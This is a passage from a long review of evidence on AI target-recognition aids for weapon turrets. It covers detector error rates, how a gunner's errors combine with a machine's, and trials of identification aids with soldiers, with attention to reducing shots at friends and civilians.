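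The longer distance affected some vehicles more than others. The detector still found 62 per cent of the T-72 tanks, and 70 per cent of the boxes it labelled "T-72" were correct. It found 44 per cent of the pickup trucks, and only 28 per cent of the boxes it labelled "pickup" were correct. A gunner who relied on the labels would have had the least reliable information about the vehicle most likely to belong to a civilian. The paper's abstract gives only the 99.6 per cent figure. That figure probably overstates the detector's performance even at the trained distances, because the test frames seem to come from the same one-minute recordings as the training frames, and many would have looked almost identical to them.

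In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, used a general image-recognition model to classify 289 pictures of military vehicles from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. The model was right 81 per cent of the time in one video, 88 per cent in another and 45 per cent in the third, a spread the researchers attribute to video quality. The task was easier than a turret's because someone had already cropped each picture around a vehicle, and the model only had to identify the type of vehicle. But nobody had trained the model for this task, and the researchers were not trying to build the best possible classifier.

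### Results for drones and birds

Drones are the main target in the Pentagon's call, and the background behind them strongly affects how well software detects them. Lenhard and colleagues tested their detectors on about 70,000 thermal frames, from recordings that they had kept out of the training. The collection covers day and night, several seasons and some fog. These are the results for the version with few false detections:

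| Background | Drones missed | Detections that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 12% | 1% |
| Sky | 22% | 3% |
| Mountains | 51% | 2% |
| Jungle | 58% | 1% |
| Buildings | 64% | 11% |
| Urban areas | 68% | 2% |

This detector also missed small drones more often. It missed 71 per cent of those that covered less than an 8-by-8-pixel square, and 34 per cent of those about 16 to 32 pixels across. *LRDDv2* (2025), which introduces a set of long-range drone pictures, also reports that detection becomes less likely as the drone gets smaller in the image. How much less likely depended on the pictures used to train the detector.

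These figures are for single frames, and a turret's camera takes many frames a second. Lenhard and colleagues mapped the misses and found that they cluster where the drone passes in front of vegetation or buildings. If misses were independent, a detector that misses 54 per cent of the time would miss the same drone in ten consecutive frames only about two times in a thousand. Because they cluster, a drone flying low along a street could stay unmarked for much of its approach.

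Descriptions of detectors mistaking birds for drones are easier to find than measurements of how often it happens. *Improving Small Drone Detection Through Multi-Scale Processing and Data Augmentation* (2025) describes a top-three entry in the international Drone-vs-Bird contest, and names the similar size and appearance of birds and drones as a major challenge. According to *SimD3* (2026), confusion is especially common at long range or in poor visibility. *UAV-DETR* (2026), which describes another detector, shows examples of birds labelled as drones, typically when the image was coarse and a real drone was flying close by. With a real drone nearby, the gunner already expects drones and has little reason to doubt another detection.

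Some figures exist for the reverse task, recognising something in order to protect it. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025) describes a system that recognises birds of prey in time to protect them from wind turbines. Its classifier mistook something else for a bird in 1.1 per cent of cases and failed to recognise a bird in 0.7 per cent. Paragliders from a nearby airfield caused extra errors. These rates cover only objects that the system had already picked out, at a site its developers knew well, where nobody was trying to evade it. The system could also identify the species with over 99 per cent accuracy after watching a bird for three or four seconds, because the bird changed posture as it flew. A turret that waited as long would use about a fifth of the 17 seconds that the Pentagon's figures allow for an approaching drone.

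Mistaking an aircraft for a drone is worse than mistaking a bird for one. Lenhard and colleagues found that their detector consistently labelled aircraft as drones, and in one picture it did so while missing the real drone. They had trained it to recognise only drones, so it had no label for aircraft.

### Where only developers' figures exist

The tests described so far used software that researchers had downloaded or built themselves. For software in weapons that armies have bought, the public usually has only the maker's statements, which seldom include an error rate.

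Makers sometimes offer numbers other than error rates. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile that can pick out fixed targets without its operator in an emergency. Its publicity says it was trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this is between 3.7 and 9.3 hours of footage at ordinary video speeds, and question whether that is enough. The calculation is a little unfair, as they partly concede, because 800,000 carefully chosen stills would be far more varied than one long film. But however the maker chose the training pictures, their number would not show how often the missile picks the wrong target.

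### Why a test score may not carry over

A detector learns from labelled examples, and armies have few of them. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a vehicle collection with 24 training pictures for each of its 15 types. Pictures of camouflaged vehicles were available for only seven of those types. Secrecy and the labour of labelling add to the shortage. Tweedell calls suitable military data extremely difficult to obtain, and this difficulty also slows updates to a detector when an enemy introduces something new.

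Unfamiliar objects are a particular problem because a detector of this kind can assign only the classes it was trained on. It may draw no box around a homemade armoured lorry, or it may label the lorry as the closest class, such as "truck". The operator cannot tell from that label that the software was never trained on such a vehicle.

Partly hidden targets cause a different error. In the camouflage pictures, foliage and netting usually left the vehicle easy to see but covered the details that distinguish one type from another. Software might then find the vehicle but misidentify its type, which may be worse for a gunner than an unmarked vehicle that he has to examine himself. Rain, snow and smoke also hide details. Liezenga and colleagues' footage included snow, rain and trees, but they did not measure the effect of each one separately.

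A drone is hard to see in a thermal image when it is about as warm as its background. Lenhard and colleagues found that their detector missed 65 per cent of drones in such frames, compared with 38 per cent in others. Thermal cameras also adjust their contrast automatically, and in one recording the detector lost a drone just as the contrast changed, although the drone was still visible. Movement blurs the image, and the cheaper kind of thermal sensor leaves a smear behind anything that moves. A gun mount that steadies its camera should reduce this, but it cannot stop a fast drone from blurring. The detector also mistook stray on-screen characters for drones, and sometimes a character covered the real drone.

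A detector can fail almost completely when used with a different camera. Lenhard and colleagues trained one on grey thermal images, and it missed 99.9 per cent of the drones in another collection, whose camera showed heat in false colours. The second collection also differed in viewpoint and scenery, so colour may not be the whole cause. Yet a detector trained on the coloured images did fairly well on some of the grey ones. An army could not have predicted either result from the original test scores, and would have had to test the detector with its own camera.

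An opponent may also deliberately try to mislead the software.

A detector's confidence values may not match how often it is right. If only 70 of every 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.9 are correct, the detector is overconfident, and a threshold chosen on the assumption that 90 would be correct will let through three times as many errors as expected. A detector whose confidence matches its accuracy on test pictures can still be overconfident in fog. In simulations, Karlson and colleagues found that the confidence value helped to predict how accurately a turret would aim at a stationary target. This helps with avoiding stray fire, but not with telling friend from enemy.

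### What it is, whose it is, and whether anyone may attack it

All the scores above measure how well a detector identifies what an object is. A turret can still fire at the wrong target after a correct identification, because the detector may not establish which side the object belongs to or whether the law allows an attack on it.

Suppose both armies use the same model of drone, and 50 of them cross a turret's view in a day, 30 flown by the gunner's own side and 20 by the enemy. The software labels every one correctly as that model, so its precision and recall are both 100 per cent. If the gunner fires at every drone it labels, 60 per cent of his engagements are against the wrong target. More training pictures would not help, because the two sides' drones look the same. The gunner needs a recognition signal or a message from whoever is flying.

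Armed civilians raise the same problem, since the label "armed person" is correct for both a shopkeeper guarding his door and a fighter out of uniform. A gunner may be able to tell them apart only because a patrol spoke to the shopkeeper that morning. The shopkeeper could even support the enemy without becoming a lawful target, since civilians generally lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

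Surrender shows most clearly that the legal question is separate from the other two. When an enemy soldier drops his weapon and raises his hands, the labels "person" and "enemy" both remain true, but attacking him, which was lawful a moment earlier, is now forbidden. The box around him may even become steadier, because a man standing in the open with his arms raised appears larger and clearer than one lying behind a wall.

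Developers could train software to recognise raised hands or a white flag and warn the gunner, which might save lives. But gestures are an unreliable sign of surrender. Wounded people may be unable to raise their hands, smoke or darkness may hide the gesture, and someone with his arms up may be waving to a friend. A gunner can misread these scenes too, but he can ask his commander, remember what happened a minute earlier, or wait to see what the person does next.

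### Can human and machine percentages be compared?

In a 2021 radio interview, General Mike Murray, then head of the US Army Futures Command, imagined a gunner who must name 90 per cent of the vehicles on a set of flash cards to qualify for his seat. Murray expected that a properly trained algorithm could do better. The gunner would then decide whether the algorithm was right before pulling the trigger.

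Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reject the comparison because they think people and software do different things when they "recognise" a target. A soldier works out why part of a scene might be a target, has a rough sense of how sure he is, and can usually cope with something new or with dirt on the lens. Software applies patterns from its training, and when none fits it still produces an answer, which Jatho and Kroll call "knowledgeless, baseless guidance". Equal scores on the flash cards would therefore come from different abilities, and would be weak evidence of how well the soldier or the software would do away from the cards.

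They support this with studies in which image-recognition software lost accuracy on new pictures of the same general kind, while people did not. Those studies date from 2018 to 2020, and software has improved a great deal since. But the fall from 99.6 to 37.7 per cent in the desert video, though also from an older detector, is the kind of failure they meant, and the newer detectors that Lenhard and colleagues tested still failed badly on unfamiliar cameras. The human side of the argument is weaker because, although soldiers can draw on context, the crews who fired too soon in the Gulf War had time to do so and did not.

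The best reply is that Murray wanted the machine only to name the vehicle, leaving the gunner to judge everything else. Naming vehicles is a real part of the job, and if armies test gunners on it with cards, they can hardly call the same test meaningless for software. If the software names vehicles more accurately than the gunner does from the same pictures, in conditions like those of the coming fight, he begins with better information, even if the two reach their answers differently. Wood and colleagues add that criticism of one military AI system does not always apply to another. An aid that distinguishes drones from birds over a single base, with one camera and a familiar sky, could be dependable even if a vehicle recogniser fails when moved to another country.

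This reply justifies comparing a person and a machine on the same narrow question and the same realistic pictures, but not comparing a developer's 98 per cent with a soldier's 88 per cent from a different test, or treating a correct label as permission to fire. Even a fair comparison would not show how the gunner behaves once he sees the label. Jatho and Kroll accept that people and machines can do far better together than either does alone, provided each has the right part of the work, and they ask armed forces to test the two as one system. For a turret, that means giving the same crews the same scenes with and without the aid, and counting the harmless targets they shoot and the enemies they miss.

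## How do the machine's errors and the operator's errors combine?

Separate tests of a gunner and a recognition aid can't show how many wrong shots the two will make together. That number also depends on whether they make mistakes about the same targets, and on how often the gunner accepts what the machine flags without checking it.

### Sensitivity and response bias

A gunner can hit more enemies by getting better at telling them from everyone else or by firing more often at everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, measures the two separately. Sensitivity is how well a person or machine tells hostile targets from others, and response bias is a general readiness or reluctance to fire.

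The theory assumes that each figure on the screen gives the gunner an impression of hostility that varies in strength. Hostile figures give stronger impressions on average than harmless ones, but the ranges overlap, so a farmer carrying a long tool may look more dangerous than a fighter whose rifle is out of sight. The gunner fires when the impression is stronger than a threshold. As with a detector's confidence threshold, lowering the gunner's threshold means shooting more fighters and also more farmers.

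Bryant and Smith give the usual formulas, in which H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z is 0 for 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and about −1 for 16 per cent. A d′ of zero means the gunner fires at friends as often as at enemies. With this formula, a positive c means reluctance to fire and a negative c means readiness. Bryant and Smith print the formula this way but interpret positive values as readiness, so their numbers are easy to misread.

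Suppose a gunner fires at 80 per cent of hostile targets and 5 per cent of others. His sensitivity (d′) is 2.49 and his response bias (c) is 0.40, a mild reluctance to fire. An aid then raises his d′ to 2.8 but also makes him more willing to fire, so his hit rate rises to 95 per cent and his false-alarm rate to about 12 per cent. He now tells targets apart better but fires at more than twice as many harmless ones. A trial that reported only sensitivity or only the hit rate would record this as an improvement.

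In a computer simulation with 24 volunteers, Bryant and Smith tested a hand-held map of friendly positions and a light on the rifle that came on when the volunteer aimed at a friend. Each aid raised sensitivity and moved response bias towards firing. Volunteers leaned towards holding fire without an aid, and towards firing with the map. They still shot fewer friends with either aid, because the gain in sensitivity outweighed the change in bias. The size of that change is uncertain, since volunteers using the same map in a second experiment showed almost no bias.

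An operator can also adopt the machine's bias. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 people at a Canadian university to look for mines in sonar pictures of the seabed. Half the pictures contained a mine, and a recognition aid drew boxes around suspected ones. The aid had two settings, and on each it judged 83 per cent of the pictures correctly. On the first setting, it raised false alarms in 12 per cent of the empty pictures and missed 22 per cent of the mines. On the second, which marked suspected mines more readily, it raised false alarms in 24 per cent of the empty pictures and missed 10 per cent of the mines.

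Participants who didn't know about the aid's settings reported mines more readily when it was set to a lower detection threshold. Those who had heard its false-alarm rate beforehand showed no significant change. If a supplier lowers the threshold of a turret's software to catch more enemies, the gunner might therefore also become quicker to judge that a target is an enemy, unless someone tells him about the change. The participants were novices who stood to lose only a small cash bonus, so the effect on a trained gunner could be smaller or larger.

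### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a turret crew has 1,000 encounters, each with one person or vehicle that the gunner might fire at. Of these, 100 are hostile and 900 are friendly or neutral. Without an aid, the gunner fires at 80 per cent of the hostile targets (80) and 5 per cent of the others (45). The crew then receives an aid that flags 95 per cent of hostile targets and 4 per cent of others, and the gunner fires only at flagged targets.

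| Arrangement | Right shots | Wrong shots | Wrong share of shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| Gunner judges each flagged target independently | 76 | 1.8 | 2% |
| Gunner approves every flag | 95 | 36 | 27% |
| Half of the wrongly flagged targets would fool the gunner too | 76 | 18 | 19% |
| Gunner approves every flag, in 2,000 encounters | 190 | 72 | 27% |
| Gunner approves every flag, and only 10 in 1,000 are hostile | 9.5 | 39.6 | 81% |

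When the gunner judges independently, a harmless target gets shot only if the machine and the gunner both misjudge it, which happens in 900 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 1.8 encounters. For hostile targets, they are both right in 100 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 76 encounters. Requiring both approvals therefore means the crew shoots 4 fewer enemies than with no aid and 19 fewer than if the gunner approved every flag, and the enemies they miss may go on to kill someone.

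Every aided arrangement in the table has a human in the loop, but with the same aid and the same 1,000 encounters, the number of wrong shots ranges from about 2 to 36, depending on how the gunner judges the flags.

Without an aid, a gunner who shares the machine's mistakes can be as accurate as one who judges independently, with each firing at 45 harmless targets. But he catches fewer of the machine's errors. If the gunner's errors are independent of the machine's, only about 2 of his 45 are among the 36 harmless targets that the machine wrongly flags. If the errors overlap as in the table, 18 are. At worst, all 36 would also fool the gunner, and his check would catch none of the machine's false alarms.

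In general,

wrong shots = harmless encounters × machine's false-alarm rate × share of its false alarms that also fool the gunner

An ordinary shooting test measures how often harmless targets fool the gunner, here 5 per cent of the time. The formula uses how often the machine's false alarms fool the gunner, which an army can learn only by testing the two together. Even a moderate correlation of about 0.4 between the machine's errors and the gunner's, where 0 means they are unrelated, raises the number of wrong shots tenfold, from 1.8 to 18.

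The example also assumes that the gunner never fires at an unflagged target, although a real gunner might. Suppose he approves every flag and also fires at anything unflagged that looks hostile to him. If his errors are independent of the machine's, the crew makes 99 right shots and 79 wrong ones. The crew made fewer wrong shots without the aid, even though the machine has a lower false-alarm rate than the gunner.

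*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) describes the same choice for doctors who use diagnostic software. Requiring a positive finding from both the doctor and the software may work better when a disease is rare, because it reduces false alarms. Accepting a positive finding from either may work better when the disease is common.

### Why the errors overlap

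The gunner and the software are unlikely to err independently because they usually work from the same picture. A shadow that makes a walking stick resemble a rifle may mislead both. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that people and language models tended to be wrong in the same direction in forecasting, a very different task. Instructing the models to reason differently from people made the errors negatively correlated in only one of 12 combinations of task and instruction.

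Overlap between the gunner's evidence and the aid's does further harm if he doesn't allow for it. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model a person who treats a machine's recommendation as independent of his own judgment, even though it rests partly on evidence he has already seen. If the two share little evidence, the aid still helps him. With more shared evidence, a weak aid makes his decisions worse because he counts the same facts twice. When nearly all the evidence is shared, either the person or the machine alone always does better in the model than the person with the aid.

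If the invented gunner's errors are independent of the machine's, a target that both judge hostile is hostile 76 times out of 77.8, or 98 per cent of the time. If half of the machine's false alarms would fool him too, this falls to 76 out of 94, or 81 per cent. A gunner who wrongly assumed independence would then feel almost certain that a target was hostile, when about one in five such targets is harmless. A radio message about who is in the street helps more than a second look at the same image, because the software hasn't already used that information.

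Errors can also overlap because a flag changes what the operator thinks. In See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance*, 12 volunteers searched 180 radar pictures for a missile launcher, with and without software that put four boxes on each picture. They found the launcher 79 per cent of the time either way, but the boxes made them more confident.

The equal averages combined two opposite effects. When the boxes covered the launcher and both vehicles parked near it, volunteers found the launcher 88 per cent of the time. When all four boxes were wrong, they found it 71 per cent of the time, less often than with no boxes. The drop came from scenes with trees and bushes. On open ground, volunteers found every launcher despite the false boxes.

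The false boxes may not have caused the whole drop, because See and colleagues compared those pictures with the complete unaided set, and pictures the software got wrong may also have been harder for people. Either explanation is worrying for a turret, because the human check was weakest where the machine had failed. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the aid itself influences people's errors, which resembled the model's more closely with its help than without it.

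Letting the gunner judge the target before he sees the flag can help keep his judgement independent. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people who searched an image before the software's marks appeared missed fewer cancers than people who saw the marks immediately, and they raised no more false alarms. However, eye-tracking research cited in the paper suggests that people search less thoroughly the first time if they expect the software to catch what they miss. Searching first also takes time, which a crew facing a fast drone may not have.

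### Faster engagements

An aid that speeds up each engagement may let the crew have more of them. In the example, a gunner without an aid makes 45 wrong shots in 1,000 encounters. A gunner who has an aid and approves every flag makes 72 in 2,000 encounters, although the share of his shots that are wrong falls from 36 to 27 per cent. He reaches 45 wrong shots at 1,250 encounters, so if the aid increases encounters by more than a quarter, it also increases the number of wrong shots. An army that published only the share of shots that were wrong would then report an improvement even though people living around the turret faced more wrong shots.

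Whether the aid caused the increase in wrong shots depends on what would have happened in the other 1,000 encounters without it. If a second crew would have handled them, two unaided crews would have made 90 wrong shots in total, and the aid reduces that to 72. If nobody would have fired in those encounters, the aid has added 27 wrong shots and 110 right ones.

Speed could do more harm by changing how the gunner checks targets. Suppose he judges flagged targets independently at a slow pace but approves every flag when he has to hurry. Doubling the pace would then raise his wrong shots from about 2 to 72. The speed measure in the Pentagon's call for recognition aids would not show that change.

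### When enemies are rare

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common hostile targets are, even if the software's error rates stay the same. With 100 hostile targets in 1,000 encounters, the machine flags 95 of them and 36 harmless ones, so most flags are correct. With only 10 hostile targets in 1,000 encounters, it flags on average 9.5 of them and 39.6 harmless ones, so about four flags in five are false. An aid that performed well on a battlefield could therefore produce mostly false flags at a checkpoint in a quiet town.

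Without the aid, the same gunner would do worse in the quiet town, making 8 right shots and about 50 wrong ones, so the aid doesn't cause this problem. But a gunner who has seen most flags prove correct may keep approving them after moving to a place where most are false.

Independent judgement helps most where few targets are hostile. With 10 hostile targets, a gunner who judges flagged targets independently fires at 7.6 hostile targets and 2 harmless ones. Compared with approving every flag, he spares about 38 harmless targets but fails to fire at 2 more hostile ones. With 100 hostile targets, he spares 34 harmless targets but fails to fire at 19 more hostile ones.

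People's error rates change with how common targets are, although the example keeps the gunner's the same at every base rate. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an earlier experiment in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and demand more evidence before they report one. In the doorway experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants likewise shot far fewer friends when few of the figures were hostile. A gunner in a quiet town would therefore probably shoot fewer wrong targets, and miss more enemies, than the example predicts.

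The operator may also stop taking the machine's flags seriously. Knocton and colleagues describe a "cry-wolf" effect, in which people who have received many false alarms begin to ignore correct ones too. Ignoring the flags would protect harmless people from the machine's mistakes but also remove much of the aid's value against a real attack.

### How real pairs perform

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which produces text or images. Pairs of a person and an AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized gain. Only 171 of the results also included the AI working alone, and in those, pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by about a third of a standard deviation.

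The same researchers' earlier review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found the same pattern for mostly older kinds of AI. According to a summary in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the review covered 106 experiments and found that pairs benefited more when the person was initially better than the machine. When the machine was better, involving a person often made the results worse.

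The earlier review is more relevant to a turret, because *AutoAnalysis*, the newer one, left out simple classifiers and rule-based decision aids. AI agents also did most of the work for *AutoAnalysis*, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. Its results varied so widely between experiments that the average can't predict how any particular gunner and aid would perform. Still, the two reviews used almost entirely different studies, and both found that adding a human check doesn't reliably make the human and machine together perform better than the better of the two alone.

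In the mine-hunting experiment, participants with some practice classified about 84 per cent of pictures correctly without the aid, and the aid alone classified about 83 per cent correctly. Together they managed about 81 or 82 per cent. Signal detection theory predicts about 90 per cent if their errors were independent and participants gave the aid's boxes the proper weight. The comparison is rough because participants were still learning during the session, but they clearly didn't get the improvement that independent errors would have allowed.

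Campagner and colleagues consider a person and a machine working as a pair, where any answer they agree on becomes the final decision. They show that when the machine is more accurate than the person, the pair can be more accurate than either alone only if the person is right more often than wrong when overruling the machine.

The invented gunner meets this condition if he judges independently. He correctly refuses 34 of the machine's 36 false alarms and wrongly refuses 19 of its 95 correct flags. The pair then makes the right decision in 97.4 per cent of encounters, compared with 95.9 per cent for the machine alone. If half of the machine's false alarms also fool him, he correctly refuses only 18 of them and still wrongly refuses 19 correct flags, so the pair's accuracy falls to 95.8 per cent, slightly below the machine's.

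Campagner and colleagues applied their test to seven sets of medical decisions, in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the software's answer and then decided. In three of the seven, doctors using the software were more accurate than either the doctors or the software alone. In all three, the doctors on their own were slightly more accurate than the software. In the other four, the software was more accurate, and doctors who overruled it were wrong more often than right. For instance, when doctors reading knee scans disagreed with the software and kept their own answer, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times.

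Most of these results rest on measures such as accuracy, which count a missed enemy and a dead bystander equally, so they don't show that a sufficiently accurate machine should fire alone. When the gunner shares half of the machine's false alarms, his check halves the wrong shots from 36 to 18 but adds 19 missed enemies, which lowers accuracy slightly. The check is worth keeping if a wrong shot is considered even a little worse than a missed enemy. A crew under attack from explosive drones may weigh the errors differently, because each drone they miss could kill them.

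Even a well-designed check can correct only the errors that a person can see. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9 per cent of the items tested, and that simply combining their judgements improved on the AI alone by 0.4 percentage points. Dividing the work may be more promising. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although their analysis can't show that the division was the cause. At a turret, the software might search for vehicles while the gunner uses radio reports and the surroundings to work out whose they are.

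### What the example leaves out

The gunner in the example looks once and then either fires or doesn't. A real gunner can wait, change his view or ask his commander, which might prevent some of the 45 wrong shots. The example also counts every wrong shot equally, whether the target is a bird or a family in a car.

The example treats the machine's false alarms as randomly scattered, but in practice they may cluster. Software that mistakes a common local type of lorry for a military vehicle will probably do so each time one passes, and on every turret that runs the same version. Thirty-six wrong flags in 1,000 encounters could then all occur in the same village in one morning. A gunner might notice the pattern after the first few and stop approving those flags. Several gunners on separate turrets, each seeing that type of lorry for the first time, would not know about the pattern unless someone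 told them.

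## Did identification aids reduce wrong shots in trials with soldiers?

Aids that recognised friends by a signal or a reported position reduced wrong shots in experiments. Boxes drawn around possible targets often helped people notice more, but had a weaker and less consistent effect on whom they shot. Nearly all of these aids were simulated, so the experimenters chose in advance which targets the aid would get wrong. The results therefore show how people react to a given pattern of errors, not how often a real product makes them.

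A targeting aid can help operators notice more targets or notice them sooner (a detection gain), or help them tell hostile targets from others they have noticed (an identification gain). A claim that soldiers "performed better" with an aid could refer to either, but only an identification gain directly reduces fire at the wrong target.

### A friend signal on a live-fire range

Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, tested 12 US military police soldiers with real rifles and ammunition. Silhouettes popped up 75 to 200 metres away for three or four seconds, or until hit. Each round of shooting had 5 friends and 10 enemies, which differed only in camouflage pattern. The soldiers had orders to shoot every enemy on sight and to minimise shots at friends.

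The aid imitated an answering signal from friendly equipment. When a soldier aimed and pressed a switch, a voice in the headset replied either "friend" or "unknown". One version identified all five friends, while the other identified three and labelled the remaining two "unknown", as it did every enemy. The soldiers knew which version they had. They also wore goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 per cent of the light, with 2 per cent being close to dusk.

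These are the average numbers of friends, out of five, that each soldier fired at:

| Light through the goggles | No aid | Aid that recognised 60% of friends | Aid that recognised every friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.67 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.83 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2% | 3.42 | 1.42 | 0 |

Without an aid, the soldiers fired at 83 of the 180 friends they met. With the less reliable aid they fired at 38 of 180, and with the fully reliable aid they fired at none. The drop with the less reliable aid was statistically clear only when the soldiers wore the darkest goggles. In the other two conditions, it could have been due to chance.

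The unaided soldiers varied greatly. Through the clearest goggles, two of the twelve shot all five friendly targets and four shot none. In the darkest goggles, the soldiers could hardly tell the camouflage patterns apart, yet their response bias moved further towards firing. Their sensitivity, calculated from their combined results, fell from about 1.7 to 0.6. Firing without being able to see the pattern would usually have been right in this trial because two thirds of the targets were hostile, but it would usually be wrong for a gunner in a town full of civilians.

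The less reliable aid seems to have protected only the friends it recognised. In each round it labelled two friends "unknown", and no soldier using it fired at more than two friends. If all 38 shots at friends were at those labelled "unknown", the soldiers fired at 53 per cent of that group (38 of 72), compared with 46 per cent of all friends when they had no aid. The difference is too small to show that unrecognised friends were in more danger with the aid than without it, but there is no sign that they were safer.

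The soldiers failed to fire at roughly one enemy in ten, with or without an aid. Their first shot at an enemy came after 3.3 seconds with the aid and 3.4 without it. Kogler had expected the aid to slow them down, because querying a target took 1.9 seconds on average, but the soldiers apparently decided faster once they had heard the answer.

That quick decision was reasonable on this range because "unknown" usually meant "enemy". With the less reliable aid, 10 of every 12 "unknown" targets were hostile. If 20 civilians had also appeared, only 10 of 32 "unknown" targets would have been hostile, and a soldier who had learned to fire on hearing "unknown" would have shot many civilians. The experiment included no civilians, so it shows how a friend signal affects the risk to friendly troops, but not how the habit of relying on it would affect the risk to anyone else.

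Engineers had estimated that the real device for foot soldiers was almost 99 per cent reliable, but Kogler warns that it would be less reliable in combat.

### A map that is ten seconds late

In the first simulator experiment by Bryant and Smith, volunteers shot fewer friends and more enemies with either the answering signal or the map of friendly positions, and the two aids worked about equally well. The volunteers were laboratory staff, students and people recruited from local universities, not soldiers. Each played a soldier at a checkpoint while figures walked past one at a time. They could tell friend from enemy by weapon, uniform, walk and whether the rifle was raised.

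People in earlier pilot tests were so worried about shooting friends that they held back too much. The experimenters therefore told the volunteers that the enemy planned to attack an orphanage and that it was crucial to stop every attacker. The number of friends shot without an aid partly reflects that story, so the comparison between conditions is more informative than the number alone.

In the second experiment, all 24 volunteers had the map, but in two of the four rounds it showed where friends had been ten seconds earlier. Bryant and Smith excluded one volunteer who had performed poorly throughout. The others shot over 90 per cent of enemies in every round, but they shot significantly more friends when the map was delayed. A friend who has walked for ten seconds may be 10 or 15 metres from his dot on the map. Anyone who assumes that a person without a dot is an enemy will then misjudge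 him, much as a soldier might misjudge a friend whose device doesn't answer.

Warning the volunteers about the map's delay made no measurable difference to how many friends they shot, even though the round with the warning always came second, when they had had more practice. Knowing that the map was late did not show them where a friend was now. They could have identified friends by their uniforms and weapons instead, but evidently they didn't do so enough.

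The second experiment had no round without a map, so it can't show whether a delayed map is worse than none. The ten-second delay was also shorter than the usual delay in real equipment, which a 2005 assessment cited by Bryant and Smith put at several minutes. A map that late may still help a gunner check whether a friendly platoon is in the area, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular figure on his screen is a friend.

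### Boxes that show only where to look

In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (2017), Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson tested detection cues with 28 soldiers who searched a virtual landscape for human figures, by day and by night. Cues improved detection, especially at night. Soldiers were also better at telling friend from enemy when a figure had a cue, even though the cues did not indicate which side the figure was on.

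The software in this experiment sometimes found one side more easily than the other. Suppose a scene has 50 enemies and 50 friends, and the software marks 40 of the enemies but only 20 of the friends. Two thirds of the marked figures are then hostile, so the mark itself is evidence about identity. The soldiers allowed for such imbalances when deciding whether a marked figure was hostile, but by less than the odds justified.

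Compared with a full adjustment, adjusting too little to software that is biased towards identifying targets as enemies leads a soldier to shoot fewer friends but miss more enemies. If the software is biased towards identifying targets as friends, he shoots more friends. Reiner and colleagues suggest telling operators about any known bias. In the mine-hunting experiment by Knocton and colleagues, similar information stopped people from drifting towards the machine's bias. With identification aids, it might help soldiers use a bias that carries real information.

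In a later Army experiment, soldiers made about as many identification mistakes with a yellow box or a soft yellow glow around the person they had to identify as they did with no aid. Gardony and colleagues (2022), in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, analysed results from 40 active-duty soldiers guarding a checkpoint in virtual reality. In each trial, a virtual soldier walked towards the participant among civilians, and the participant had to decide from his camouflage whether to shoot him or let him pass.

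Overall, the soldiers shot 31 per cent of friends and let 15 per cent of enemies pass. The first rate is high partly because a third of the trials used camouflage that blended the two sides' patterns almost evenly, and in those trials the soldiers were wrong half the time, no better than guessing. When the pattern was clear, they misjudged 6.6 per cent of figures, and misjudged enemies more often than friends.

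The simplest explanation for the experiments' different results is that targets were harder to find in one than in the other. In the checkpoint scene, the soldier always appeared in one of four places, and participants spotted him just as quickly without a box, so the box gave them no extra time to examine him. In the other experiment, figures were hard enough to find at night that a cue helped, and the soldiers taking part may have used the time saved to look more closely. If so, a turret's detection cues would be most likely to improve identification at night or at long range.

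The checkpoint software also marked civilians by mistake, usually three or four at a time. But the participants knew about this error and had instructions to ignore marked civilians, and only their decisions about the approaching soldier were scored. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a gunner without that instruction would shoot a civilian because the software had marked that person.

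### False marks and missed targets

*Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018) compared two kinds of software error. The 140 participants, students and online workers, clicked on every tank they could find in computer-drawn grassland. For one group, the software failed to mark some tanks. For the other, it marked every tank but also put a tank symbol over some houses. In both groups, the share of correct marks ranged from 25 to 100 per cent.

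False marks did much more harm than unmarked tanks. People who saw false marks were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as people whose software left tanks unmarked, and about twice as likely to click on something that wasn't a tank. Even a small share of false marks made people miss more tanks than they had with no aid. People never did worse with unmarked tanks than with no aid, since they could still find those tanks themselves. False marks did the most damage at long distances, where people could not easily check whether a mark was right.

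Participants also changed how long they searched each scene, apparently without noticing. Those shown false marks searched for less time as the marks became more common, whereas those whose software left tanks unmarked searched for longer. Yet both groups reported similar trust in their software. Monfort and colleagues think the clutter from false marks made people give up on checking. They accept that soldiers would be more motivated, but expect them to tire on a long watch too.

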